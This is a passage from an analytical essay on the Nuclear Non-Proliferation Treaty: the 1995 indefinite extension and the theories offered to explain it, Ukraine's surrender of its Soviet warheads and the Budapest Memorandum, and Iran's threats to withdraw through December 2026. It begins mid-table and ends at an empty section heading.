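| Principles and objectives | A test ban by 1996, talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons, and "determined pursuit" of cuts | A timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons |
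| Middle East resolution | A call for all states in the region to join the treaty, and support for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction | A demand addressed to Israel by name |
| Security Council Resolution 984 | An updated promise of help for members that suffer nuclear attack or threats | A binding treaty against the use of nuclear weapons on members |

The principles also included a rule the exporting states wanted, under which new supplies of nuclear material and equipment would go only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Canada and the United States had been moving towards this rule since the 1970s, and the buyers now supported it.

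The Security Council had adopted Resolution 984 unanimously on 11 April, six days before the conference opened. It updated Resolution 255 of 1968, and this time all five nuclear-weapon states joined in the common statement behind it. In the same weeks, the nuclear powers pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. According to the UN report *Work on nuclear-test ban continues*, the pledge made an exception for cases of invasion or other attack. Egypt's delegate, Nabil Elaraby, said that neither resolution gave any real protection. Egypt had said much the same of Resolution 255 when it ratified the treaty. Belize, by contrast, told the conference that it would continue to rely on its nuclear-armed allies.

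The conference adopted the Middle East resolution last. The Arab states, led by Egypt, had made clear that their agreement depended on progress over Israel, and 14 of them had written a stronger draft. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored the weaker text, and the conference waived its 24-hour rule to adopt it the day after they submitted it. Iraq complained that the Americans would allow the text to name Israel only if it also named Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which had not yet joined the treaty either (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting*, 1995).

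According to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference Adopts Resolution on Middle East*, Arab states say they agreed to the extension because of this resolution. But on the day of the extension, Elaraby said Egypt "cannot support" indefinite extension in the circumstances, Syria refused to agree to it, Lebanon entered a reservation, and Iraq and Libya opposed it. In exchange for the resolution, the Arab states stayed silent when Dhanapala asked for objections.

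The wording of the extension made that silence easier. The decision declares that the treaty shall continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for it, so a government could let the text pass by accepting that a majority existed, without endorsing permanence itself. Malaysia still insisted that there was no consensus, and said that a secret ballot would have ended differently. Nigeria thought so too. Their suspicion cannot be tested now, but it is a reason not to assume that all 111 sponsors supported the extension willingly.

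### Gibbons's theory and the four cases

Gibbons explains the outcome by American leadership. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* she ranks states by how deeply they are embedded in the American-led order, meaning how many interests and values they share with Washington, and predicts which tools it will need to win them over. Shaw lists four:

- low-cost diplomacy, such as a message from an embassy;
- high-cost diplomacy, such as a request from one national leader to another;
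- positive inducements, such as nuclear assistance;
- coercion, such as a threat to withhold other aid.

A highly embedded state needs only the first, while moderately and weakly embedded states need the next two. Hostile states face coercion, which often fails.

Her cases for 1995 were Japan, South Africa, Indonesia and Egypt. Japan fits the theory easily, since it not only supported permanence but lobbied other countries for it. South Africa fits reasonably well, because winning its support took letters, visits and some concessions. Indonesia and Egypt are harder to fit because Washington failed to persuade either, as the Belgian political scientist Tom Sauer points out in the roundtable that Craig and colleagues published on the book. Egypt is the harder of the two. It had been receiving American aid since the 1970s and had given way in 1981, when it wanted reactors. In 1995 it was at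 least as closely tied to Washington, but it refused. Its quarrel over Israel and the lack of any reactor on offer explain the difference better than how embedded it was.

Michal Onderco, who has written his own history of the extension, thinks Gibbons pays too little attention to the allies. He argues that the United States succeeded because it was at the centre of diplomatic, trade and military networks and could get others to lobby for it. Graham's recollections support this. France lobbied its West African allies, Australia and Japan sought support from other governments, Canada presented the proposal, and Russia also helped. Gibbons accepted the point and said she could have said more about the European states. Craig and colleagues object that the network was itself a product of American dominance after the Soviet collapse, which left non-aligned states with no rival superpower to turn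 to. That may explain why such a campaign could work in 1995, but not why South Africa and Indonesia ended up on opposite sides, since both faced the same superpower.

Nicholas Miller's objection, which came up over Egypt's ratification, is more fundamental. He doubts that a personal appeal from an American president can be separated from coercion, because the government receiving it will wonder what would happen if it refused. Gibbons replied that she might now distinguish public from private coercion, with Washington threatening hostile or distant states openly and pressing its friends behind closed doors. This distinction changes the theory more than she suggests. If it is right, embedded states may be easy to persuade partly because they have more to lose, so a hint is enough. In Verdier's terms, they face a large penalty, *d*, which nobody needs to state. The remarks about Mexico's rescue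 package look very much like such a hint.

### Promises in place of leverage

The 1995 conference is the best test of the disarmament bargain after the treaty's own negotiation, and it provides little support for it. Members who cared about disarmament knew the risk of making the treaty permanent. Indonesia said that permanence would remove the sense of urgency from Article VI, and Nigeria said much the same. Yet members made the treaty permanent without getting a legally binding commitment from the nuclear powers in exchange. The *Washington Post* judged that the United States had conceded "surprisingly little", and Craig and colleagues call the package a face-saving exercise in which the other members gave up their only leverage. The Philippine delegate, who supported a permanent treaty, described the first two decisions as "sugar-coating".

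However, the states that demanded disarmament were mostly not the ones that gave up the leverage. The majority for permanence included NATO countries, former Soviet allies and small states with little at stake. Indonesia and its co-sponsors were outnumbered and took what promises they could get, rather than choosing to trade their leverage for them.

The promises seem to have mattered to some governments between the two camps. South Africa made its support depend on them, and Kenya said that it would have sponsored indefinite extension without hesitation if the conference had treated the three decisions as a package from the start. Tanzania, which had stayed out until 1991 because it thought the treaty discriminatory, joined the compromise with what its delegate called "understandable reluctance". By winning over such states, the package allowed the conference to extend the treaty without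 a vote rather than by a contested majority. The treaty would probably have become permanent anyway, although some sponsors of Canada's proposal may have signed because South Africa had already outlined its terms.

Bangladesh made the best argument that members kept their influence when the treaty became permanent. Its delegate said that an indefinite treaty also makes the nuclear powers' obligations indefinite, and that the treaty would suffer if even a few countries decided it had failed. Iran went further and spoke of a "conditional" indefinite extension. But the decision contains no condition that would end the treaty if the nuclear powers broke their word, and *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) describes the decisions as "interlinked but not conditional".

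The nuclear powers kept the promise with the nearest deadline, which was to finish negotiating a test ban treaty by 1996, but the treaty has never entered into force. By 1996 the main nuclear powers had enough test data to maintain their arsenals, so the ban also served to make testing harder for newcomers. Negotiations on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons have not begun, and the Middle East has no zone free of nuclear weapons.

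Sauer thinks Gibbons contradicts herself on disarmament. She shows that Washington repeatedly won support while the nuclear powers did little to make the treaty fairer, but then advises those powers to take disarmament more seriously. Miller asked why disarmament should start to matter now. Gibbons replied that she had found little evidence that promises to disarm had brought states into the treaty or its later additions, but that the past might not be a guide. Frustration has grown, as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shows, and the United States may have less power to overcome it.

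Sauer and Joelien Pretorius have proposed that a large group of members with good records leave the treaty together, to stop lending legitimacy to the nuclear powers. Withdrawal has been the strongest sanction remaining to members since 1995. Gibbons answers that a joint withdrawal would not bring disarmament closer, and that the departing states would lose the inspections that reassure them about one another. No group of members has withdrawn together.

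## Ukraine, which gave up the weapons on its territory

Ukraine has stayed in the NPT despite having had more reason than most members to withdraw. It joined on 5 December 1994, after agreeing to send Russia all the nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union had left in Ukraine. The same day, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

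### Who controlled the warheads

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former American diplomat, counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 bombers and about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine also had some 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads.

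Ukraine had the weapons but could not fire them on its own. Under an agreement of 30 December 1991, the Russian president would decide on any use, with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine began to assert "administrative control" in April 1992, and the forces that ran the missiles gradually swore loyalty to Kyiv. Both governments later said that a launch needed orders from both the Russian missile headquarters and the Ukrainian president. Ukraine also wanted a "blocking button" to stop a launch. But *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a study based on archives and interviews, reports that the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told the government that nobody could add one without Russian consent.

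Ukraine had more physical control over the weapons than Washington realised. American officials had assumed that Russian soldiers guarded the bunkers holding spare warheads, but in the autumn of 1993 they learned that only Ukrainians did. Russian officers were not very worried, since they had served with the guards in the Soviet missile forces, but they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

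Soon after independence, senior officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day discussing with government officials what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukraine would need its own system for controlling and launching the missiles. It would have to maintain warheads that lasted no more than 10 to 15 years, dispose of old ones, and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. It had no test site and no Soviet test data to show whether the warheads still worked. Pifer estimates that such a force would probably have cost billions of dollars, if not tens of billions.

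Ukraine did have some advantages. Its factories had built the SS-24, the most modern of the missiles on its territory, and Russia relied on those factories to service some of its own missiles. But the missiles in Ukraine were designed to strike the United States, whereas Ukraine feared Russia. In Verdier's terms, the cost of the bomb, *c*, was still very high for Ukraine, even though it already had thousands of warheads. The government never published the review, perhaps because doing so would have weakened its position in the talks that followed.

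### From the first renunciation to the Lisbon Protocol

Ukraine had renounced nuclear weapons before it became independent. In July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire them. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power station had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft the declaration, said another reason was that Soviet technology and control systems would tie a Ukrainian nuclear force to Russia's and so prevent full independence. That year Ukraine also asked to join the NPT, partly to remind the world that it existed, but Moscow blocked it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*.

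In December 1991 President Leonid Kravchuk agreed that the tactical weapons would leave Ukraine by July 1992 and the rest by the end of 1994. Within weeks Ukraine and Russia were disputing Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and the division of the Soviet army. Kravchuk halted the transfers in early 1992, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads. In April the Rada for the first time demanded security guarantees as a condition of disarmament. The transfers resumed that month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling, and finished in May. Kravchuk, visiting Washington, was still telling reporters that half the weapons had yet to leave.

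START I, the American-Soviet treaty on strategic arms, also had to be changed because the Soviet Union no longer existed. On 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, under which the four successor states took the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. The protocol also committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter, Kravchuk promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine within seven years.

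Ukraine gained formal recognition as a successor to the Soviet Union, at least for the START I treaty. It also gained bargaining power, because Russia's parliament then refused to let START I take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all joined the NPT. Ukraine could therefore hold up arms cuts that both the United States and Russia wanted.

### Ownership without possession

In December 1992 the Ukrainian foreign ministry told Western embassies that Ukraine did not intend to possess nuclear weapons and had not tried to gain control of them, in keeping with Article II of the NPT. But it claimed that Ukraine owned every component of the warheads on its territory. Kravchuk believed this ownership entitled Ukraine to compensation. Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister who led the talks with Russia, went further and wanted to keep some of the missiles until Ukraine had found another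 way to protect itself.

Budjeryn finds very few Ukrainians who argued openly for a permanent nuclear deterrent. The best known was Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile general and member of parliament, and even he thought Ukraine would have to run it jointly with Russia. Ukraine's foreign ministry answered that Moscow would agree only in return for a close political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid.

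Russia rejected the ownership claim because a state that owned nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear member. In September 1993 Kravchuk and President Boris Yeltsin announced a deal at Massandra, in Crimea, but it collapsed almost at once, partly over whether Ukraine would transfer "all" its warheads. In November the Rada ratified START I on conditions that alarmed Washington, rejecting the commitment to join the NPT and claiming that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads.

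The United States had by then decided to join the talks directly. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Two days earlier, Kravchuk had told Clinton in Kyiv that he was having second thoughts. Clinton warned him that backing out could seriously damage relations with the United States, and Kravchuk gave way.

### What Ukraine asked for and what it received

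| What Ukraine wanted | What it received |
| --- | --- |
| Legally binding security guarantees | Political assurances, with a promise to consult |
| The value of the uranium in its long-range warheads | Russian fuel rods for its power stations, starting with 100 tons of fuel against at least 200 warheads within ten months |
| The value of the uranium in the tactical warheads already gone | A Russian write-off of some $400–520 million in energy debt |
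| Money to destroy missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million in American disarmament aid |
| A say in how and where Russia dismantled the warheads | Ukrainian monitors at the dismantling in Russia |
| Recognition as owner of the weapons | Payment for the uranium, which Ukraine treated as recognition |

The uranium in a warhead is far more enriched than a power station needs, so Russia could dilute it and return part of its value to Ukraine as fuel. The Russian atomic energy ministry was short of cash, and the United States advanced it $60 million to start. Accounts differ on how Ukraine was compensated for the tactical warheads. Pifer describes a cancelled debt, while Budjeryn and a report from Harvard's Belfer Center say that the fuel covered both tactical and strategic warheads.

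The three presidents kept two commitments out of the published text. In a private letter, Kravchuk promised that every warhead would leave by 1 June 1996, a date that he thought would cause trouble in the Rada. Yeltsin's letter promised Ukraine payment for the tactical warheads, which Russia wanted kept private so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same.

The United States also offered general economic aid. By March 1994 it was planning to give Ukraine $700 million, including the money for disarmament. This aid compensated Ukraine for weapons it already had, so the case offers little evidence about the peaceful-use bargain.

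The Rada dropped its conditions on START I in February 1994 but still did not approve the NPT. Leonid Kuchma, a former director of the factory that had built the SS-24s, became president in July and soon talked of keeping those missiles and fitting them with conventional warheads. By September the country needed large loans from the International Monetary Fund to end hyperinflation and stabilise its currency. When Thomas Graham came to Kyiv that month to argue for the NPT, he found that Ukrainian leaders had already decided to join.

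On 16 November the Rada approved accession by 301 votes to 8, but its law still called Ukraine the owner of the weapons. American and British lawyers were willing to accept this as non-nuclear membership, but the Russians were not. Ukrainian and American diplomats therefore agreed on a covering note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and finished the wording hours before the ceremony in Budapest. The last warheads left for Russia on 31 May 1996.

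### Assurances in place of guarantees

The Budapest Memorandum, which the leaders of Ukraine, the United States, Russia and Britain signed at that ceremony, has six points. The three nuclear powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not threaten or use force against it, and not use economic coercion to make it serve their interests. They repeated their general pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT. They promised to seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffered aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". All four signatories agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

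Nearly all of this restated earlier promises. James Baker, President George H. W. Bush's secretary of state, feared that a new commitment to Ukraine would bring requests from every other former Soviet republic, so his officials assembled the text from existing commitments, such as the UN Charter and the 1975 Helsinki agreement on European security. Both the Bush and Clinton administrations also wanted to avoid a treaty that would need the Senate's consent. The consultation clause, which mattered a great deal to Kyiv, was added later.

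The Americans insisted on the word "assurance" because "guarantee" suggested the kind of commitment they had made to their NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so at the January 1994 talks American negotiators read a statement into the record that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts meant "assurance" in the English sense. The Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed this.

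No signatory promised to defend Ukraine. If Russia invaded with conventional weapons, as it later did, the memorandum committed the other signatories only to consult. The promise about nuclear attack had the same weakness as Resolution 255, since Russia can veto Security Council action.

According to Budjeryn, Ukrainian leaders knew how little they were getting. The Rada added a precaution in Article 4 of the accession law, which states that Ukraine would regard the use or threat of force against its territory, or economic coercion by a nuclear state, as extraordinary circumstances that jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording about supreme interests comes from the NPT's withdrawal clause. Egypt had attached a similar but vaguer statement to its ratification in 1981.

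### Recognition, pressure or payment

Budjeryn argues that scholars have underestimated the NPT's role in Ukraine's decision. Nobody disputed that Ukraine could inherit Soviet tanks and aircraft, and without the treaty its claim to the nuclear weapons would have been much stronger. But the treaty's 1967 cut-off left no category for a new state that inherited an arsenal. Ukraine tried to fit its claim into those rules by saying it owned the weapons without possessing them. Kazakhstan instead pointed out that the Soviet Union had tested on Kazakh soil since 1949 and called itself a "temporary" nuclear state. Baker answered that the treaty had no such status.

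Budjeryn also stresses that Ukraine's leaders wanted recognition as an independent European democracy. They did not want to be grouped with Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, which American officials in the early 1990s were calling "rogue" or "pariah" states because of their suspected weapons programmes. In an internal paper of February 1993, the foreign ministry warned that a Ukraine with nuclear weapons would become a "violator of the international nonproliferation regime" and set a dangerous precedent. The ministry wrote the paper for Ukrainian leaders, so it is better evidence of official thinking than a public speech.

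This evidence also fits the pressure explanation. The foreign ministry worried about what other governments would do, and it later accused the Rada's hardliners of ignoring the risk of isolation and sanctions. The United States and its allies had told the former Soviet republics that diplomatic recognition depended on a pledge to disarm and join the treaty. Until June 1993, Washington also made disarmament aid conditional on the Rada approving both the Lisbon Protocol and NPT membership. Budjeryn concedes that great-power policy mattered, but thinks that without a nearly universal treaty behind it, American and Russian pressure might have backfired and disarmament would have taken longer.

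American policy gives her argument some support. In 1991 Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, at first welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons beyond Russia as a way to protect the new states from Moscow. Baker wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet collapse, and his view prevailed. Concern for the treaty and its coming extension conference was one of the main reasons Washington then held firmly to this position. Without the NPT, Ukraine might have found more sympathy in Washington.

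The timing of the Rada's votes suggests that payment and reassurance persuaded Ukraine to join. The treaty's rules did not change between November 1993, when the Rada refused to join, and November 1994, when it agreed. In that year Ukraine secured fuel, debt relief, aid and the promise of a signed document on its security, and its economic need grew. Pifer writes that American officials made the most progress after Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Kyiv in October 1993 and described a relationship that would extend beyond nuclear weapons. Washington's earlier focus on the warheads had probably made them more valuable to Ukrainians for bargaining.

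Each explanation therefore seems to account for a different part of the decision. The treaty helps explain why Ukraine's government asked for compensation and never for a permanent place among the nuclear powers. Western pressure made delay damaging, while the payments and assurances led the Rada to vote when it did. Sweden's leaders had largely decided that a bomb was wrong or dangerous before the NPT existed. Ukraine's leaders cared at least as much about what others would think of them as about whether the weapons were wrong or dangerous, although Kravchuk disliked the weapons themselves.

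The nuclear umbrella explains very little here. Ukraine wanted one and joined without it.

### Membership after the invasions

Ukraine first used the consultation clause in March 2014, as Russian troops were taking control of Crimea. The meeting took place in Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend, Budjeryn told Connecticut Public (2022). Russia argued that it had made its promise to a different Ukrainian government. Budjeryn rejects this excuse because states sign agreements with countries, not particular governments.

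Article 4 of the accession law covered almost exactly this situation, so Ukraine could have cited it as grounds for withdrawing. Ukraine did not do so in 2014 or after the full-scale invasion of 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky came close to raising the possibility on 19 February 2022, five days before that invasion, when he told the Munich Security Conference that if the signatories again failed to consult, Ukraine would have every right to doubt all the decisions of 1994, which included joining the NPT.

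Since then Zelensky has mostly used the subject to ask for protection. In October 2024 he said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO. Later that day he said Ukraine was choosing NATO and was not building a bomb. According to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, which has an interest in making Ukraine look dangerous, he told *Le Monde* in March 2026 that he would like nuclear weapons as well as security guarantees. The same paper quotes him telling the *Financial Times* in July that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and that a country without them was not in the "club".

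In early December 2026 Zelenskyy told *The Telegraph* that Ukraine would like its allies to extend their nuclear umbrella to it, similar to NATO's collective guarantees (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zelenskyy backs extending nuclear umbrella to Ukraine*). The Lithuanian news site 15min reported from the same interview that he wants British nuclear weapons to protect the country. Ukraine could accept such protection and remain in the treaty, as West Germany did.

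Russia wants Ukraine to have neither that protection nor a nuclear bomb. In June 2026 President Vladimir Putin repeated that Ukraine should be neutral, outside any bloc and non-nuclear. Ukraine's NPT membership already requires it to be non-nuclear, and the other two conditions would keep it out of NATO.

Some Ukrainians think the decision of 1994 was a disaster. Kostenko told the Ukrainian news site LB.ua in June 2026 that the war would not have begun if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons. Budjeryn disagrees. In an essay that Euromaidan Press republished as *Was Ukraine's nuclear disarmament a blunder?*, she calls the story of naive leaders who gave up a mighty arsenal for empty promises "facile". According to the Arms Control Association's review of her book, Ukraine could have put together a deterrent, but it "needed to join the international community more than it could afford to defy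 it".

Kostenko's claim is hard to test because it assumes that Ukraine would have reached 2014 with working weapons and without an earlier crisis. Its warheads were nearing the end of their service life in the 1990s, and Pifer thinks that trying to keep them might have caused a crisis with Russia. However, he also writes that few people in 1994 saw a risk of major war with Russia, so Ukraine's leaders may have underestimated the future value of a deterrent.

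In Verdier's terms, the invasions raised *z*, the value of a bomb to Ukraine, far above what its leaders had assumed in 1994. But the cost of building one had also risen, because the warheads and silos were gone, and Ukraine would have had to do it during a war with a nuclear power. The penalty for leaving the treaty, *d*, had probably grown most of all, because Ukraine now depended for weapons and money on Western governments that strongly support the NPT. Zelensky does not usually defend membership as a matter of principle. His requests suggest that he stays in the treaty largely because he still hopes for the alliance that Ukraine failed to obtain in 1994, and a weapons programme would put that at risk.

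## Iran, which has threatened to leave

Iranian leaders speak of leaving the NPT as a threat, whereas Ukraine's leaders have mostly raised the subject of nuclear weapons to ask for protection. The Iranian threats have become more frequent since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Members of Iran's parliament have repeatedly drafted withdrawal bills, but none has passed, and Iran was still a member in early December 2026.

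### Membership under the Shah and after the revolution

Iran signed the treaty on 1 July 1968 and ratified it in February 1970, under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. It gave up little. Its only reactor was a small, US-supplied research reactor, and Iraq, its main regional rival, had ratified a few months earlier. Membership became more useful after 1974, when the Shah announced plans for about twenty power reactors and turned to West German and French companies to build them. But those plans came four years after ratification and cannot explain it, so Iran's ratification, like Mexico's, is weak evidence for any of the five explanations.

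The revolution of 1979 ended Iran's alliance with the United States, but Iran remained in the treaty, and staying required no new decision. The new government halted most nuclear construction, then revived it in the 1980s. It needed foreign help, and in 1995 Russia agreed to finish the power station at Bushehr that a West German company had begun.

Since then Iran has defended its membership mainly by arguing that the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV includes enriching uranium on its own soil. The article does not mention enrichment, and the American interpretations that reassured West Germany in 1967 treated whatever the treaty did not prohibit as lawful, which favours Iran's reading. Iran's opponents reply that the right depends on keeping the promise not to seek weapons, and that Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors for years. From 2006 the UN Security Council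 ordered Iran to stop enriching. A 2015 agreement with six world powers allowed it to enrich to a low level and gave it relief from sanctions, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and Iran later far exceeded its limits.

The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By the IAEA's count, Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that having the material did not mean Iran had a bomb. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

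### The finding, the strikes and the sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined on 22 June. Over the twelve days of bombing, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

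Britain, France and Germany then used the snapback clause in the 2015 agreement, which let them restore the old UN sanctions without the risk of a Russian or Chinese veto. The sanctions returned on the last weekend of September 2025. They brought back the Security Council's order to stop enriching uranium, which weakened Iran's case under Article IV. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are valid.

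On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strikes were aimed largely at military targets but also hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, in which Iran reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT and promised not to build nuclear weapons, as the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported. The two governments had sixty days to negotiate a final agreement. On 8 July President Trump declared the ceasefire over and American strikes resumed, according to the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik. The sixty days ended on 17 August without an agreement.

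### Bills that parliament has not passed

Members of parliament were preparing the first withdrawal bill during the first bombing campaign, as the foreign ministry confirmed on 16 June 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint. The ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said the government would have to enforce any bill that parliament passed, but repeated that Iran opposed nuclear weapons. Parliament instead passed a narrower law, which President Masoud Pezeshkian signed in July. It suspended inspectors' access until Iran's nuclear sites were secure.

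The European decision to use snapback revived the idea of leaving. Iran International's *Iran's parliament to debate urgent bill on quitting NPT* (2025) reported that members would debate an emergency bill on 7 September. By the end of the month they had submitted more than 15 proposals, and the national security committee had chosen one draft, according to the Iranian agency IMNA's *Draft Plan for Iran's NPT Withdrawal Finalized, Awaiting Parliamentary Decision*. But on 28 September the speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, blocked a discussion of withdrawal in a closed session, according to a hardline member quoted by Iran International. The next day the committee's spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, said that parliament saw no reason to remain a member, but admitted that the draft was not on the agenda (dpa's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2025).

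In November 2025 the IAEA's board adopted another resolution against Iran. Iran International then reported that withdrawal was "one of the preliminary options" and that a decision might come within days, but none came.

The second war led to a more ambitious bill. On 28 March 2026 Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, proposed leaving the NPT, repealing the law that had put the 2015 agreement into effect, and making new agreements on peaceful nuclear technology with partner countries. Iranian media said the bill would have "triple urgency", but parliament had not met in person since the war began (Flatoff 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). Meanwhile, Iran submitted five working papers to the treaty's review conference, which suggested that it meant to attend as a member.

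After the June memorandum collapsed, members of parliament again pushed for withdrawal. In August Ebrahim Rezaei called withdrawal the "best response" to American economic pressure, and on 20 September supporters sent a bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Iran's state broadcaster Press TV (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Nine days later a deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider the proposal (Israel National News, *Iranian official*, 2026). The Russian agency RIA Novosti reported that on 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, told the Iranian agency Fars that several bills were ready and that parliament would act urgently once the country's leadership agreed.

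Parliament alone cannot take Iran out of the treaty. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, can veto its bills, and the supreme leader makes the final decision on strategic questions. The leadership has therefore been able to let withdrawal bills accumulate without committing itself. Rahman Ghahremanpour, a Tehran analyst, says in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) that members of parliament have discussed leaving many times, but leaving has never become government policy. He thinks the talk is mainly meant to win concessions from Washington and the Europeans.

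Statements by Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, support this view. In September he said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). He added that Iran still followed Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. By 1 November he was saying more specifically that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume*, 2026). The threat had begun as a protest against attacks and sanctions, and he was now using it to deter another attack.

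### Iran's status in early December 2026

Iran has not given the three months' notice that Article X requires. On 31 October its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that Iran remained a party to the treaty and would keep its obligations, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. On 23 November Baghaei said that Iran had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

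Iran's cooperation with inspectors has almost stopped. In November 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that were not hit in the June attacks. A year later, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Inspectors have not visited any of the sites bombed in June 2025 since the attacks. They cannot say what happened to the highly enriched uranium, which they should check every month under the agency's guidelines. They also cannot say exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

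*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November. They cited Grossi's repeated statements that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation". Iran does not dispute the obligation. It told the agency in November that it would resume full safeguards as soon as "legal and actual conditions" allowed, but that it could not discuss this while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Legally, Iran is a member that accepts the treaty's duties but has postponed carrying out most of them.

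### What Iran still gets from membership

Iran keeps the benefits of membership while avoiding most inspections. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, told DW that staying in the treaty while limiting inspectors' access keeps other governments uncertain about Iran's capabilities and intentions. Withdrawal, he said, would remove much of that uncertainty "without offering any clear advantage". Leaving would mainly give Iran the legal freedom to build a bomb, which is of little use to a government that says it does not want one or that would prefer to build it in secret.

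Membership also gives Iran its best legal argument for enrichment. If it left, Article II would no longer bind it, but it could not claim a right that other members have recognised. It would be a non-member enriching uranium against the Security Council's orders, with a stock close to weapons grade. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that leaving could also complicate civilian cooperation with other countries, including Russia's work at Bushehr.

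The diplomatic benefits of staying in the treaty depend on Iran's being a member with a grievance. Russia told the IAEA's board that nothing in the agency's latest report called for a resolution against Iran (*Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). Venezuela spoke for a group of states at the same meeting, and Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, endorsed its statement (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025). At the 2026 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of 35 vice-presidents over American objections (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference ended without agreement, and when its president asked for agreement on procedure alone, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

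That support probably does not extend to withdrawal. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in September 2026 that neither Russia nor China favoured it. In November Trump said he had discussed with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, at a summit in Shenzhen, how to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Asked whether Iran needed Russian and Chinese consent to change its nuclear policy, Baghaei replied that it would consult both countries but decide for itself on matters of national security. Russia and China have their own reasons to want Iran to stay, because the treaty gives them a privileged position as nuclear-weapon states.

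The most serious consequence of leaving would be how other governments interpreted it. Bayat expects that they would almost certainly conclude that Iran wanted a bomb or the option to build one. The three months' notice would give Israel and the United States time to attack before Iran was free of its obligations. Iran would therefore risk a third war by leaving, while South Korea would mainly risk its fuel and trade.

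### The case for leaving

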